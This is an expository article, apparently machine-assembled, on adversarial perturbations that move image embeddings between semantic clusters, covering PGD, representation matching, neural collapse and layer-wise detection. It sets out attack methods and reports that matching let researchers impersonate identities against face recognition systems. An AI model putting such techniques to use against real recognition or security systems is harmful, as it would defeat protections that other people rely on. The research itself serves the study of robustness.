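# Adversarial perturbations that move images between semantic clusters in embedding space

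## Image embeddings, their clusters and small perturbations

An image encoder is the part of a neural network that turns an image into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. That vector is the image's embedding. Pictures of the same kind of thing usually get similar embeddings, so the embeddings of dog pictures tend to be near each other and farther from those of truck pictures. A semantic cluster is a group of nearby embeddings whose images people would put in the same category.

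In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that a change to a picture too small to notice can make a network give it whatever label the experimenter chooses. They altered a set of photographs until AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet recognition contest the year before, labelled each one an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image. Later experiments tracked the embedding as well as the label, and showed that an altered picture's embedding can end up in the middle of a cluster where any human viewer can see the picture does not belong.

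### From pixels to a vector

A computer represents a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high as 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. The photograph can be thought of as a single point in a space with that many dimensions. A small change to the picture is a short step in this space.

The encoder passes the numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before and applies a simple non-linear rule to the result, such as replacing negative values with zero. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) used their own copy of AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. A convolutional layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, while each unit in a fully connected layer takes input from the entire layer before. The eighth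 layer produces scores for 1,000 object categories, and the seventh, which is the final hidden layer, outputs the embedding.

The category scores are only weighted sums of the numbers in the embedding. So whatever the network uses to separate the thousand categories has to be present in the embedding already, in a form simple enough for a weighted sum to pick out. ("Representation" is the wider word, for the activity of any layer.)

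Many image encoders now produce no category scores, and their embedding is the output of the last layer. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained one such encoder on unlabelled images. Its output can be used to classify images, detect objects and segment scenes without changing the encoder.

### Three ways to measure a cluster

One way to locate a class in embedding space is to take the mean of the embeddings of all its images. A new image then belongs to the class with the nearest mean. This method is crude, because a class that forms two separate groups has a mean in the gap between them, but the distance from the mean gives a single number for how far an image has moved from its class.

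Another way is to look at an image's nearest neighbours in embedding space. *Growing to See* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical procedure. It embeds all 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. For each of 50,000 further images, it finds the most similar training embeddings and predicts the image's category by a vote in which closer neighbours count for more.

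The remaining method is to freeze the encoder and fit a linear classifier, one layer of weights that maps embeddings to categories. This tests whether flat boundaries can separate the classes, which is a weaker condition than each class forming a tight cluster. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues report the accuracy of both the neighbour vote and the linear classifier for two encoders trained without labels. For one trained by the DINOv3 method, the neighbour vote was right for 82.17% of images and the linear classifier for 83.40%. For a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches of images, the figures were 31.40% and 60.28%. Part of that gap may arise because the linear classifier also received an average over the image's patches, which the neighbour vote did not use. Still, an embedding can evidently hold much information about categories without grouping images by category,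 so a high linear score is poor evidence of clusters.

### Why the clusters look like human categories

Donahue and colleagues gave an early demonstration that a network's late layers can group images by meaning. They plotted the features with t-SNE, a method that lays out high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep neighbours together, and coloured each point by a broad category. The late-layer features formed clear regions. On SUN-397, a separate collection of scene photographs, indoor and outdoor pictures occupied different parts of the plot, although the network had been trained only on object labels. On ImageNet pictures, neither an early layer of the same network nor two older, hand-designed ways of describing images showed such grouping. With 30 training images per class, a linear classifier on the late-layer features reached 86.9% accuracy on Caltech-101, a standard set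 of object categories.

The plots and scores show that the network groups pictures much as people do, but not which properties of the pictures it uses to group them. People understandably take the grouping as evidence that the network has learned the categories, especially when the encoder was trained without labels, because the dogs end up together even though nobody supplied the category "dog".

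t-SNE plots can also make clusters look more distinct than they are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that adding the same constant to every squared distance between points does not change which t-SNE plots are possible. Suppose points are 1 apart within a cluster and 2 apart between clusters. Adding 100 to each squared distance makes the distances about 10.05 and 10.20. The silhouette score, which compares distances within and between clusters and runs from −1 to 1, drops from 0.5 to about 0.015, so the clusters have almost disappeared, but the possible plots are the same.

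Bergam and colleagues also proved that no t-SNE plot can show a point as extremely far from all the others, and in their tests t-SNE often drew distant outliers inside the clusters. If a perturbation moves an image's embedding far from all the others, the plot could therefore still show it as an ordinary member of some class. Preliminary tests suggest that UMAP, the other popular method, has similar failings. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly interpret the distances between clusters in plots that do not preserve those distances. t-SNE plots are still useful because they tend to show clusters that are well separated, but claims about where a perturbed image has moved require distances from the full embedding space.

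### The budget and the search

With no limit on changes, an experimenter could simply replace a picture of a dog with one of a truck. Experiments therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε, which most often caps the change to any one pixel value. A common choice is 8/255, meaning that each pixel value, a whole number from 0 to 255, can move up or down by at most 8. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, call this the community-wide standard for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small photographs.

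The cap on perturbation size is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person". *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) did much to establish this set-up, and it leaves better notions of perceptual similarity to future research. For handwritten digits, it allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 of the full range, which is easy to see, although the digits stay readable.

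Within the budget, the usual search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, $y$ is its correct label, and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. In words:

1. Work out, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
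2. Move every pixel value by a small amount α in that direction.
3. Wherever the total change now exceeds ε, cut it back to ε (this is the Π).
4. Repeat.

Su and colleagues used ten steps with α = 2/255. They note that attacks of this type can reduce the accuracy of a network with standard training to 0%. A "targeted" attack, which aims for a particular wrong label, replaces $y$ with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. The method also works without labels. If $L$ is the distance between the image's embedding and a chosen point, the same loop can move the embedding towards that point. Representation matching does this with a point taken from another photograph.

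Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. Other gradient-based methods therefore probably won't find much stronger perturbations, though they could all miss a rare one that is far worse.

Adversarial training uses this search while the network is still learning. For each training image, PGD or a similar method looks for the perturbation within the budget that most misleads the current network. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on those perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, a network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the standard way classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly. With adversarial training at a budget of 8/255, accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, and accuracy under attack was 56.1% against a single large step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD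 and 45.8% against twenty. Robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly after the strongest perturbation tried, is an upper estimate because a stronger perturbation might lower it further.

### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to explain how a perturbation too small to see can greatly change a network's output. Suppose a linear unit has 150,000 inputs, about the number of pixel values in a photograph, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises each input by 0.03 where its weight is positive and lowers it by 0.03 where its weight is negative. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is close to the 8/255 budget. Each change adds 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003 to the sum, so all 150,000 together add 45. The budget limits the change to each input but not the number of inputs,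 so the total shift grows with the size of the picture.

If the signs were random, most contributions would cancel, and the typical shift would be 0.0003 times the square root of 150,000, or about 0.12, which is nearly 400 times smaller. Experiments with noise are consistent with this. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still got 51% right. Optimized changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, also found that ordinary photographs were remarkably stable under random noise. More surprisingly, the adversarially perturbed photographs were fairly stable too. Changing all of their wrong labels took noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation, so these images are not isolated points in pixel space.

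Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a real linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With a perturbation budget of 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. The perturbation is the pattern of signs of the classifier's weights, and a person looking at it would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

Deep encoders are not linear, which weakens the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which real networks were markedly less linear along the direction given by the gradient signs than along random directions, the opposite of what the linear explanation assumes. Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large shift, but this can't be the whole mechanism in an actual encoder.

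### Changing the label, leaving a cluster, joining another

A report that a perturbation "worked" may mean that the label changed, that the embedding left its own cluster, or that the embedding became a typical member of another cluster. These outcomes do not always occur together.

In a one-dimensional example, dog embeddings have a mean of 0 and truck embeddings have a mean of 10. Nearly all images lie within 2 of their cluster's mean, and the boundary between the labels is at 5. A perturbation that moves a dog image from 1 to 5.5 changes its label and moves it out of the dog cluster, but only into the gap between the clusters. A perturbation that moves it to 9.5 gives it an embedding typical of a truck. In two dimensions, a perturbation could also move the image far from every other dog without changing its label. If the two clusters were broad enough to touch, the label could change while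 most of the image's neighbours were still dogs.

Attacks differ in how far they move an image into the wrong class's cluster. *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš, 2022) used small networks for digits and CIFAR-10 images. At each layer, it counted how many of a perturbed image's neighbours came from its correct class and how many from the class the network wrongly gave it. Two methods that look for the smallest total change often left the image with more neighbours from the correct class, even near the last hidden layer. With PGD, almost all the neighbours tended to come from the wrong class. This is likely because methods that minimise the change stop just past the boundary, while PGD keeps increasing the loss for as long as the budget allows. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) describes a similar spread between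 attacks, using the 75 nearest training images at each layer. The aim of the attack also matters. Su and colleagues found that untargeted PGD broke up the cluster structure, whereas targeted PGD put images almost exactly on the mean of the target class.

An embedding that moves to another cluster is better evidence about the clusters than a changed label. If a picture of a dog gets the embedding of a typical truck, and people see no truck in it, then something people cannot see was enough to put it there. This raises the question of whether the truck cluster itself depends on patterns people cannot see. Goodfellow and colleagues leaned towards a harsh view of what networks learn, comparing it to a Potemkin village, a façade that works only on naturally occurring images. They thought it was clearly a mistake to treat distance between network features as a measure of how different two pictures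 look.

A perturbed photograph of a dog that lands in the truck cluster does not necessarily share features with photographs of trucks. An encoder compresses about 150,000 numbers into a few thousand at most, so a huge number of different inputs must have nearly the same embedding, and most of them look nothing like photographs. The encoder might place real trucks in the cluster because of their wheels and cabs, and the perturbed dog because of a quirk in its weights that no photograph of a truck triggers. Or the perturbation might contain a faint pattern, called a non-robust feature, that also appears in photographs of trucks and that the encoder uses to place them. The perturbed dog has the same embedding in either case, so examining the embedding more closely cannot show which explanation is correct.

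## Matching one photograph's representation to another's

In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) tried to alter one photograph invisibly until a network's internal activity for it nearly matched its activity for a second, unrelated photograph. This is harder than changing a label, which only requires pushing the embedding over a boundary. In one example, a photograph of a car produces almost the same activity as a photograph of a dog. They were the first to fully demonstrate that a small perturbation can give a picture the embedding of almost any other picture the experimenter chooses.

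### The search

The photograph that the search alters is the source image, $I_s$, and the one whose representation it has to match is the guide image, $I_g$. Writing $\phi_k(I)$ for the representation of image $I$ at layer $k$, the problem is

$$\min_{I}\ \lVert \phi_k(I)-\phi_k(I_g)\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert I-I_s\rVert_\infty<\delta$$

The first part is the squared distance between two lists of numbers. The second keeps every pixel value within δ of its value in the source, so δ is the perturbation budget. The formula doesn't use class labels. Sabour and colleagues solved the problem with L-BFGS-B, a standard optimizer that respects upper and lower limits on each variable. It does the same job as PGD but uses how the slope is changing as well as the slope itself.

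They mostly used δ = 10 on the 0–255 scale, slightly above the common budget of 8, and saw negligible distortion at that setting. Larger budgets made the noise visible, but they found no natural photograph in which the guide was visible. They judged this by eye and ran no test with human observers.

Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet whose embedding is the 4,096 numbers in its seventh layer, FC7. For 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures, matching at FC7 gave the altered image the guide's class in 95% of cases. None kept the source's class, so the other five must have received some third class. With five other networks, two of them trained wholly or partly on scenes instead of objects, the altered image received the guide's class in 97 to 100% of cases. The search did not use class labels, so the predicted classes changed only because the embeddings did.

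The change builds up through the layers. Sabour and colleagues took the units that were active for either the source or the altered image and calculated what share were active for both. The share was 78% in the first convolutional layer, 60% in the third, 33% in the fifth and 12% in FC7. They also reconstructed images from their representations. Reconstructions from the lower layers looked more like the source, and those from the higher layers looked like the guide.

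### Is the altered image a typical member of the new cluster?

Even if a perturbation changes an image's label and its set of active units, the image's embedding could still lie in a region where no photograph's embedding falls. Most of the paper's measurements address this possibility.

The simplest measure of the match is the distance from the altered image to the guide divided by the original distance from the source to the guide. This ratio averaged 0.12 at FC7 with δ = 10. At that ratio, if the source and guide started 100 units apart, the altered image would end up 12 units from the guide and therefore at least 88 from the source. Tests on more than 20,000 pairs compared these distances with those within clusters. Only 8% of altered images were as close to their source as two pictures of the source's class typically are to each other. The altered image was usually much nearer to the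 guide than real pictures of the guide's class are to their nearest neighbours.

Distances can mislead when some parts of embedding space are denser than others, so Sabour and colleagues also compared the three training images nearest to the guide with the three nearest to the altered image, leaving out the guide itself. All three were the same in 71% of pairs for CaffeNet and in 72 to 91% for the other networks. At least two were the same in 95 to 100% of pairs. They then ranked the altered image against the training images of its new class by average distance to its three nearest neighbours, which shows whether it sits in a dense or sparse part of the class. The median difference between its rank and the guide's was about 6 percentile points for CaffeNet and between 1 and 6 for the other networks, although the largest difference for CaffeNet was 65 points.

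Sabour and colleagues also tested whether the altered image differs from the guide in the same ways that real pictures do. For each guide, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to 15 of its 20 nearest neighbours, so that it stretched along the directions in which those neighbours differ, and centred it on the guide. They then calculated the likelihood of the altered image under this distribution and compared it with the likelihoods of the five remaining neighbours and of the 41st to 50th nearest. The altered images fitted the local distribution well. Results were similar for guides the network had not seen in training, so the fit does not depend on the network having memorised the guide.

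Because a Gaussian may fit badly where the cluster curves, they added a measure that assumes no particular shape. With $x_1,\dots,x_k$ as the 15 reference neighbours, $g$ as the guide and $z$ as the point under test, angular consistency is

$$\Omega(z,g)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\langle x_i-z,\ x_i-g\rangle}{\lVert x_i-z\rVert\,\lVert x_i-g\rVert}$$

Each term is the cosine of the angle between the directions from $z$ and $g$ to the same neighbour. A value of 1 means that the neighbours lie in the same directions from both points. All the neighbours would lie in roughly one direction from a point far outside the cluster, so that point would score lower. The altered images again scored like ordinary members.

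These tests overlap because all of them are centred on the guide, so any point close enough to it will pass every one. They do add evidence that a distance ratio of 0.12 is close enough, given how far apart real pictures are. The Gaussian test is also limited because its fifteen points can span at most 14 of the 4,096 directions. In the other directions, it can measure the size of a deviation but can hardly distinguish its kind. A detector with far more data might still tell the altered images from real ones, and Sabour and colleagues left open whether someone could train one.

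### Comparison with attacks on the label

Sabour and colleagues ran some of the same tests on images made by the method of Szegedy and colleagues, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. These images were less typical of their new class. They were not close even to their own nearest neighbour, and a Gaussian fitted around that neighbour described them poorly. They also kept more of the source's activity. At FC7 they shared 39% of active units with the source, compared with 12% for representation matching. In the fifth convolutional layer, the figures were 70% and 33%.

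The label attack stops as soon as the label changes, which complicates the comparison. Aiming at a representation also doesn't guarantee a typical embedding. When Sabour and colleagues took one large step towards the guide's representation, the results also fitted the local distribution less well than those of the full search. As with targeted PGD, most of the adversarial images in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) had representations close to those of real images of the target class. The label attack's untypical embeddings are probably due as much to stopping early as to aiming at a label.

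### Steering a network that has learned nothing

One possible explanation is that the perturbation adds non-robust features, which the network learned from real photographs, to the source image. Sabour and colleagues tested whether the effect requires learning by repeating the search on untrained copies of CaffeNet.

One copy had ordinary random weights, drawn from the distribution used to initialize CaffeNet. The other had random orthonormal weights, meaning that the weight vectors within a layer all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Ordinary random weights stretch some directions and squash others, which orthonormal weights do less. The table gives the average distance remaining between the altered image and the guide at FC7, as a share of the original distance.

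| Budget δ (of 255) | Trained | Random orthonormal | Ordinary random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The search did as well on a copy of the network with orthonormal weights as on the trained network, and on a copy with ordinary random weights it still closed about three quarters of the gap at δ = 10. Neither copy had learned anything from photographs, so the perturbations could not have worked by imitating learned features. Being able to steer an embedding to a chosen place therefore does not prove that the encoder relies on learned features that people cannot see.

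Images can also be matched this way without a neural network. According to *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), Tatu and colleagues showed earlier that adversarial noise can give any two images nearly identical representations in SIFT, a hand-designed way of describing images.

The results in the table suggest that training may have some effect. CaffeNet's training starts from ordinary random weights, and at δ = 10 the search got twice as close with the trained network as with those weights. In the second convolutional layer, the trained network was easier to steer than either random copy, with 0.66 of the gap remaining against 0.78 and 0.81. It is unclear from this experiment whether training added something for the perturbation to use or only produced weights that spread their influence more evenly, as the orthonormal ones do.

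### Why untrained networks are so easy to push

Mathematicians have since proved that sensitivity to tiny changes is normal in random networks. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, consider a random convolutional network with a yes-or-no answer, given by the sign of a single output number. Their argument rests on three facts, each true with high probability:

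1. The output is small, at most some constant $a$ in size.
2. The gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the output's fastest change, has length at least $C$.
3. Within a distance of $2a/C$ from the image, the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$.

The slope therefore stays at $2C/3$ or more along a path of length $2a/C$ that follows the gradient, so the output changes by at least $4a/3$. This is more than $a$, so the output's sign flips. The path's length does not grow with the number of pixel values, $d$, while the length of the picture's vector grows with $\sqrt{d}$. The change needed is thus $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the vector's length, up to a constant factor. For a photograph with 150,528 values, that is on the order of one part in 388. Daniely and Mehalel prove that a single gradient step of this size is enough with probability at least 0.95.

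Their proof requires each unit to apply a smooth non-linear function, which excludes units that replace negative values with zero. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) allows such units and networks of any width, but only fully connected networks. Measurements in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) agree with the theory. The relative distance to the closest adversarial example shrank as $1/\sqrt{d}$ in untrained networks, including small convolutional ones.

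Flipping one sign is much easier than setting 4,096 numbers at once, so these theorems do not cover representation matching. Matching FC7 presumably works partly because CaffeNet's input has 154,587 numbers, nearly 38 for every number in FC7, which leaves a lot of freedom. The second convolutional layer has 186,624 numbers, more than the picture, and matching there was much less successful. But layer size does not explain everything, since the search got closer to the guide in the third convolutional layer than in a smaller normalization layer before it.

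Sabour and colleagues also checked whether matching follows from the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues. They measured how much each number in FC7 responds to a tiny change in each pixel value of the source, and used those slopes to build a fixed linear approximation of the network. They then found the best perturbation under this approximation and tested it on the real network. It mostly failed, leaving at least about 80% of the original gap between the representations, whereas the full search left 50% or less. So the network is not close to linear across the range of allowed perturbations. The full search also uses slopes, but it apparently does better because it measures them again as the image changes.

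### What the random network leaves open

A random network has no clear semantic clusters, but its outputs carry some information about classes because similar pictures produce similar outputs. In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features*, Amid, Anil and colleagues (2022) described each image by the outputs of thousands of separate random networks. For every architecture they tried, a linear classifier did better with this description than with raw pixels. But in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) used the same Caffe reference design and found that random lower layers worked less well for ImageNet classification than layers copied from a network trained on other categories.

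In the copies of CaffeNet with random weights, the search moved one picture to another's position, but there was no cluster of dogs there. Sabour and colleagues reported only distance ratios for these networks, not the neighbour or likelihood tests. The random-weights result shows that steering does not need non-robust features, though they may still play a part in trained networks.

If a perturbation contained a pattern that marks dogs in real photographs, other networks trained on similar photographs should tend to classify the altered image as a dog too. Sabour and colleagues found that other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, but usually did not assign them the guide's class. The 54% is also hard to interpret because they gave no error rate for the unaltered sources. Yosinski and colleagues report that the Caffe design has a top-1 error rate of 42.5% on ordinary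 ImageNet test images, so a good part of the 54% could be ordinary error.

Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, got a much clearer result when they used representation matching to fool a second network. They counted only images that both networks had classified correctly before the change, and allowed a larger perturbation budget of about 18/255. On CIFAR-10, 75% of the images altered for one network received the intended class from another, compared with 43% for the best rival method. On ImageNet, the second network misclassified 81% of the images but gave only 2.6% the intended class. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that the perturbations exploit more than the quirks of one network. The 2.6% on ImageNet would be consistent with most of the steering being specific to the network, although Inkawhich and colleagues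 attribute it to less accurate models whose classes are poorly separated.

### Where matching failed, and later uses

Representation matching did not always work well on low-resolution pictures and hand-drawn characters. Sabour and colleagues succeeded with some handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, but for others they had to raise the perturbation budget until traces of the guide became visible. This is consistent with the effect coming from many small changes that add up, since a small picture has fewer pixel values to change (3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image). Image size can't be the only factor, though, because Inkawhich and colleagues later did well on CIFAR-10 with deeper networks and a larger budget.

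After CaffeNet was trained further to recognise photographic styles, matching at FC7 often stopped well short of the guide's representation, while matching the class scores remained easy. Picture size cannot explain this failure either. Sabour and colleagues suspected that the extra training had distorted the embedding, so that minimising distance in it was no longer useful. Whatever the cause, the ease of matching depends on training as well as architecture.

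Later work applied matching to general-purpose encoders such as CLIP and ImageBind, and used it to build whole training sets. Matching also proved effective against face recognition systems, which often store the average embedding of several photographs of a person and accept a new photograph if its embedding is close enough. In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) used these averages as targets, though an average need not be the embedding of any actual photograph. They also replaced L-BFGS with gradient steps that needed less computation. Starting from photographs of 12 people, they tried to impersonate each of 2,622 identities. They could impersonate every identity against systems that compare distances between embeddings, with thresholds that accept one ordinary impostor in a thousand. Against the network's own classifier, they succeeded about 98% of the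 time.

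## Perturbed images that land on another class's centre

Unlike representation matching, an ordinary attack on the label does not target a particular location in embedding space. Su and colleagues measured where such attacks leave an image. They used networks late in training, when the embeddings of each class shrink almost to a point and the points form a regular pattern, which makes it much easier to measure where a perturbed image has gone.

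### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found this pattern in three kinds of network trained on seven standard datasets, and named it neural collapse. It develops when training continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly. Four changes then occur together:

1. The embeddings of each class shrink towards their class mean.
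2. The class means, measured from the average of all the embeddings, become equally long and spread out at equal angles.
3. The weights that compute each class's score line up with that class's mean.
4. The network's answer for an image becomes the class with the nearest mean.

The angle depends only on the number of classes, $C$. Scale each mean to length 1 and call the results $u_1,\dots,u_C$. They add up to zero because they start from their common centre, so

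$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_{c=1}^{C}u_c\Big\rVert^2 = C + C(C-1)\cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta=-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

A squared length can't be negative, so no arrangement can make all the angles wider than this. For ten classes, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96.4 degrees. For 100 classes, the angle is about 90.6 degrees. The arrangement needs an embedding with at least $C-1$ dimensions. In *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, Alcala, Andreeva and Kobzar (2026) study the other shapes that appear when there are too many classes for that.

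In a fully collapsed network, the dog mean is therefore exactly as far from the cat mean as from the truck mean. The clusters match human categories, but the distances between them no longer reflect which categories people find similar.

### Where the perturbed embeddings go

Su and colleagues trained two standard convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 passes through the images, long enough for collapse. They then perturbed the training images with PGD at a budget of 8/255. For comparison, they added random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, which is at least as large on average as the PGD perturbation.

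The noisy images were almost indistinguishable from the unaltered ones on every measure of collapse. But when Su and colleagues grouped the PGD images by their correct class, they found neither tight clusters nor equal angles.

The structure partly came back when Su and colleagues grouped the images by the class the network had wrongly given them. The average embedding of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as the ordinary mean of that class. They call this "cluster leaping". They describe the angles between the group averages and class means as generally small, and note for scale that 0.2 radians is only 11.4 degrees, compared with 96.4 degrees between classes. However, the averages varied in length, and some classes received far more images than others.

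Untargeted PGD only increases the loss for the correct class, so it would not obviously move an image to another class's centre. With ten collapsed classes, a perturbation could lower the dog score by moving the embedding directly away from the dog mean. The embedding would then be about 84 degrees from each of the other nine means and close to none of them.

The geometry makes a jump to another class's centre less surprising. When the network is confident, the loss depends mostly on the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct score. Since the score weights line up with the class means, the quickest way to raise the cat score relative to the dog score is to move the embedding straight from the dog mean towards the cat mean. But the loss keeps growing beyond the cat mean, and an embedding that continued along the same line would turn away from the cat mean's direction again, by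 up to 42 degrees.

### How exact the landing is

Averaging can make perturbed images seem closer to their new class's mean than they are. Suppose every perturbed image stopped exactly halfway between its original class mean and the new one, and each class received equal numbers of images from the other nine. Every image would be 48 degrees from its new class's mean. But the deviations would cancel in the average, which would point exactly at the new class's mean and have 4/9 of that mean's length. The small angles for untargeted attacks are therefore weak evidence about where individual images land.

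A second experiment avoids most of this problem. Su and colleagues perturbed the images of each class towards the next class in the list, and those of the last class towards the first. In the usual order of the CIFAR-10 classes, cars are sent to birds and horses to ships. All the images received the intended label. Because each group came from a single class, its average would have been 48 degrees from the target class's mean if the images had stopped halfway. Instead, the averages were very close in angle to the means of the unperturbed images in the target classes, and the angles between the averages were nearly equal.

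So targeted perturbations move images most of the way to an unrelated class, but the match is precise only for the average direction of their embeddings. The individual embeddings were more scattered around that direction than those of unaltered images, and on CIFAR-10 the average embeddings still differed in length.

The results were similar for CIFAR-100 and for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images. Smaller budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 disturbed the clusters less, and the disturbance grew steadily with the budget.

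### Which class an image moves to

An untargeted attack can move an image to any wrong class, but some classes are much more common destinations than others. In *MadNet*, Rozenberg, Elidan and El-Yaniv (2019) compared these destinations with the distances between every pair of class means in a 56-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They attacked the network with the Carlini–Wagner method, which looks for a small total change, and counted which classes the images moved to. Trucks often became automobiles and dogs often became cats, in each case the nearest class. Rozenberg and colleagues say that distance gives only partial information about the new class, and they do not report a correlation across all the pairs, so it is unclear how well distance predicts the destination.

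People also find trucks similar to automobiles and dogs similar to cats. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) found the same tendency on a larger scale in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. They collected 289,244 perturbed images that had fooled a network other than the one they were made for. In 71% of cases, the wrong class was among the fooled network's top five for the unaltered image. Of the perturbed images of canines, 84.6% were classified as another canine, mostly a different breed of dog, compared with about 13% if the wrong class were chosen at random. For hoofed mammals, the figures were 44.3% and less than 2%. The PGD budget was 38/255, nearly five times the usual one, so even large perturbations mostly moved images to related classes.

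A perturbation that moves an image from one dog breed to another is weak evidence about whether the dog cluster depends on patterns people cannot see. The two breeds may share nearly all their visible features, so a small change could be enough to switch the class. The targeted experiment by Su and colleagues is more informative because a car and a bird have little in common.

Under full collapse, all the class means are equally far apart, so the distances between them cannot predict anything. But real networks are rarely fully collapsed, and the little variation left inside each cluster can still carry information. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the ten classes merged into five pairs. The embeddings appeared to collapse into five clusters, but a clustering method could still recover the original ten classes from them.

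An image's position within its own cluster may help determine where a perturbation moves it. In small networks for handwritten digits, Pócoš and colleagues found that unaltered images were already closer, on average, to the class the attack later gave them than to the other wrong classes.

### Where in the network the move happens

Su and colleagues also calculated the class means of the unaltered training images at each layer and assigned each perturbed image to the class with the nearest mean. In the early layers of a network with standard training, this method classified about 40% of perturbed images correctly, although the network itself misclassified almost all of them. It worked for both training and test images. The perturbed images were also about as clustered as the unaltered ones in these layers, and the difference in clustering appeared only later in the network.

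Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, turned this into a recognition method. Their system first tries to detect perturbed images. For images that seem unaltered, it accepts the network's own answer. For the rest, it takes a vote among three middle layers, each of which assigns the image to the class with the nearest mean. The system correctly classified 44.2% of perturbed CIFAR-10 test images with one network and 46.1% with another, compared with about 5% for the networks' own outputs. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from about 92% to between 80 and 83%.

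Sun and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks have an inherent robustness. That is too strong, because their attack was designed to change the final output, and an attacker who knew about the vote could target the middle layers directly. Such an attack might be harder, since Sabour and colleagues had more trouble matching representations in an early layer than in the last hidden layer, but their experiments don't suggest it would fail. The 40% figure from Su and colleagues has the same limitation, because it shows where an ordinary perturbation takes effect and is not a robust accuracy for the early layers.

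The move is often uneven across layers as well as late. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured how much a perturbation changed the representation at each layer, adjusted for the layer's size, and divided each change by the one at the layer before to get a ratio of amplification. They used harmless changes such as crops, flips and random noise to set an upper limit for normal amplification. Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the limit at some layer, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, the largest ratio made up about 70% of the sum of all the ratios.

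Ordinary attacks typically cause a large jump, but a successful attack may not need one. Some images made by two of the attacks stayed within the normal limit at every layer. Yun and colleagues also built a detector that looks for inconsistencies between layers. When the detector was set to raise false alarms on 5% of ordinary images, an attack designed to evade it fooled the network and escaped detection in about 77 to 79% of cases.

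Pócoš and colleagues found that images perturbed with PGD moved towards the wrong class mostly in the last few hidden layers of two convolutional networks, but gradually across the layers of a small fully connected one.

### Networks trained to resist perturbations

In experiments by Su and colleagues, adversarial training kept perturbed training images with their correct class. Training continued until the networks classified every training image correctly, both unaltered and perturbed. Neural collapse then occurred for both sets of images, and the two sets had the same class means, though the perturbed images were more scattered around them. Assigning each training image to the nearest mean in the final hidden layer was therefore robust as well.

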